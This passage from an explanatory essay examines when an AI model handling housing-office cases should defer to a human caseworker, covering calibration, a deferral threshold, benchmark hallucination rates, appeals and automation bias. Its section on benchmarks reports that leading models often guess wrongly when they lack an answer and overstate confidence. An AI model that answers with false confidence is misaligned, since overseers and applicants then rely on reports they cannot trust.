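This rule depends on the model knowing its own reliability. Suppose it reports 0.93 for a large group of cases but is right in only 80% of them. Over 100 such cases:

| Who decides | Right | Wrong | Cost of asking | Total value |
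|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, if 0.93 were accurate | 93 | 7 | 0 | 65 |
| The model, as it really performs | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| The caseworker | 95 | 5 | 25 | 50 |

The model follows the rule and keeps all 100 cases, so the office loses everything it would have gained if the model had asked. A model is called *calibrated* when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A less able but calibrated model that reported 0.80 would have handed over all 100 cases and done much better.

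The office can fix this fault if it keeps records. Once the office knows that the model is right 80% of the time when it reports 0.93, it can treat every such report as 0.80 and send those cases to the caseworker. About 100 checked cases are enough to reveal an error this large, because a model that was right 93% of the time would almost never get 20 of them wrong. But the correction may stop working when the cases change, for example after the council replaces its hostels with motels.

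More generally, if the person is right with probability *h*, a mistake costs *L* and asking costs *a*, the model should decide alone only when

p > h − a / (1 + L)

Raising the penalty for a mistake from 4 to 9 moves the threshold only from 0.90 to 0.925. The threshold never goes above 0.95, however large the penalty, because beyond that point the model is more reliable than the person it would ask.

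People other than the caseworker can also be worth asking. Suppose the model has a 0.80 chance of being right, and messaging the sister would raise that to 0.94 but take 0.05 off the value of the decision. Asking her and then deciding is worth 5 × 0.94 − 4 − 0.05, or 0.65, which is more than handing over the case is worth.

The rule also assumes that each case has a right answer. The office can ensure this for most cases by defining "right" as whatever its published policy requires once all the facts are known. If the policy allows either household, a probability can't settle the choice, and the model should pass it to people with the authority to decide, much as Chang proposed. The office's values of 1 and −4 are also normative assumptions. Someone who thinks it is worse to wrongly refuse a family than a single adult would need different values for each.

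### How often models guess

The leading models of late 2026 differ widely in how willing they are to admit they don't know something. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics when it was introduced (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The firm argued that tests which reward right answers without penalising wrong ones encourage companies to train models that attempt every question. All but three of the models it tested then were more likely to answer a hard question wrongly than correctly.

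Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it doesn't get right, so it measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had dropped from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. By November it had risen again, to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one other model recalled more facts (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

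Google's models guess much less often than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Opus 5.5. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%. The article doesn't give this figure for Opus 5.5, but the model's overall score implies about 65%, if that score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, as it appears to be for the two Gemini models. The table shows what would follow per 100 questions, under the housing office's values, if a caseworker took every question the model declined.

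| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of its answers that were right | Value to the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% | 5 |

The model with the least knowledge does best, and the one with the most does far worse than sending every question to the caseworker, which would be worth 50. No caseworker would get 95% of such obscure questions right, but Opus 5.5 still comes last even if handing over a question is worth nothing.

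The rates come from factual questions, so they don't show how often a model would guess about a brother-in-law its file doesn't mention, or be too sure of a moral judgement. Any answer also counts as a guess, even one the model marks as doubtful.

Another of the firm's tests measures stated confidence directly. It covers "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of options and give a probability for each. If *p* is the probability a model gives its chosen answer, and *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, Artificial Analysis scores each question as

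50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

This score is the average payoff from a deferral rule like the office's across every possible threshold. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best decision models scored 72 or 73 out of 100 on an index built mainly from this score. The index also tests whether a model's probabilities stay the same when someone reorders the options or reverses a yes-or-no question. Its material includes CVs, receipts and workplace documents, but no moral dilemmas.

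An office shouldn't rely on the average alone. By this formula, a model that reports 0.93 but is right 80% of the time scores about 81.2, while an equally accurate model that reports 0.80 scores 82.0. The scores are close because the overconfidence only matters for thresholds between 0.80 and 0.93. The office's threshold of 0.90 is in that range, so it would let the overconfident model decide cases that the model gets right only 80% of the time. The office needs to check the model's reliability at the threshold it will actually use.

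### Reasons, appeal and someone answerable

Suppose the office writes to the mother, "Another household has a greater medical need, and you have somewhere to stay." She can ring the same day and explain that she has somewhere to stay only until Friday. A letter that said only "We considered your application carefully" would not have prompted that call. Giving specific reasons is therefore partly a courtesy and partly a way to collect the fact that the form left out.

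This works only if the letter gives the reason that decided the case. A model's explanation may not be the real one, so before sending the letter the office should alter the file and see whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. Johnson and colleagues argue that people, too, may often invent reasons for their behaviour afterwards, but that explanations can still be useful if they constrain what someone does next. For example, an office that cites medical need in one decision can be held to that reason in later ones.

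An appeal lets someone correct a mistake that all the earlier steps missed. It must come before the man moves in, so the office would need to hold the flat for a few days. It must also be easy to use, because people may otherwise let a wrong refusal stand. In Medicare Advantage, an American programme in which private insurers cover older people, patients and doctors appealed only about a tenth of the refusals of advance approval in 2022, and the insurers reversed about 83% of those, according to the health research organisation KFF. People probably appeal when they have a good case, so a much smaller share of the other refusals would have been wrong. Still, some of the people who didn't appeal must have had good cases too. At the housing office, the man who plays down his illness is unlikely to contest a refusal.

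A successful appeal fixes only one case, so someone must be responsible for correcting the others. Australia's "robodebt" scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year, even if they had earned it all in a few months. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the country's appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that this method could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his rulings in court, but it kept using the method until 2019. A named official who had to respond to every successful appeal and had the power to suspend the system might have ended it two years earlier. For the same reason, a caseworker who vouches for a model's recommendation needs the authority to reject it.

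### When the reviewer is wrong too

Defenders of automated decisions can fairly object that all this puts too much trust in human beings. Kilov and colleagues' raters often disagreed about which answer was better, and officials with power over people's lives can disagree far more. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one immigration judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building.

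Showing reviewers a machine's answer can make their judgements worse. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly only about 20% of the time, and the most experienced about 45%.

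Some reviewers barely look at the cases they decide. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months using a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a medical file. Cigna disputed the report and said that the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures.

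The deferral rule gives a value for this kind of review. If the model is right 80% of the time and the caseworker approves everything it recommends, passing a case to her is worth 5 × 0.80 − 4 − 0.25, or −0.25. Letting the model decide alone was worth 0, so the office pays for her time and gets the same mistakes. If she reads half the files properly and approves the model's recommendations on the rest without checking them, the average rises to about 0.13, still well below the 0.50 assumed in the rule.

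The office could make her review more useful by having her write down her own choice before she sees the model's, so that it can learn from any disagreement. A manager could also add a few test files in which the model's recommendation ignores an obvious fact, such as the broken lift, and see how many she catches. Her score should replace the assumed 95% in the rule, and it should be measured on the kind of cases the model passes to her, which are likely to be the hard ones.

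If the reviewer turns out to be right only 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.75. The model could then decide alone even when its estimated chance of being wrong is nearly 25%. At that threshold both options have a negative value, so the office would need a better reviewer or a better model before using the rule.
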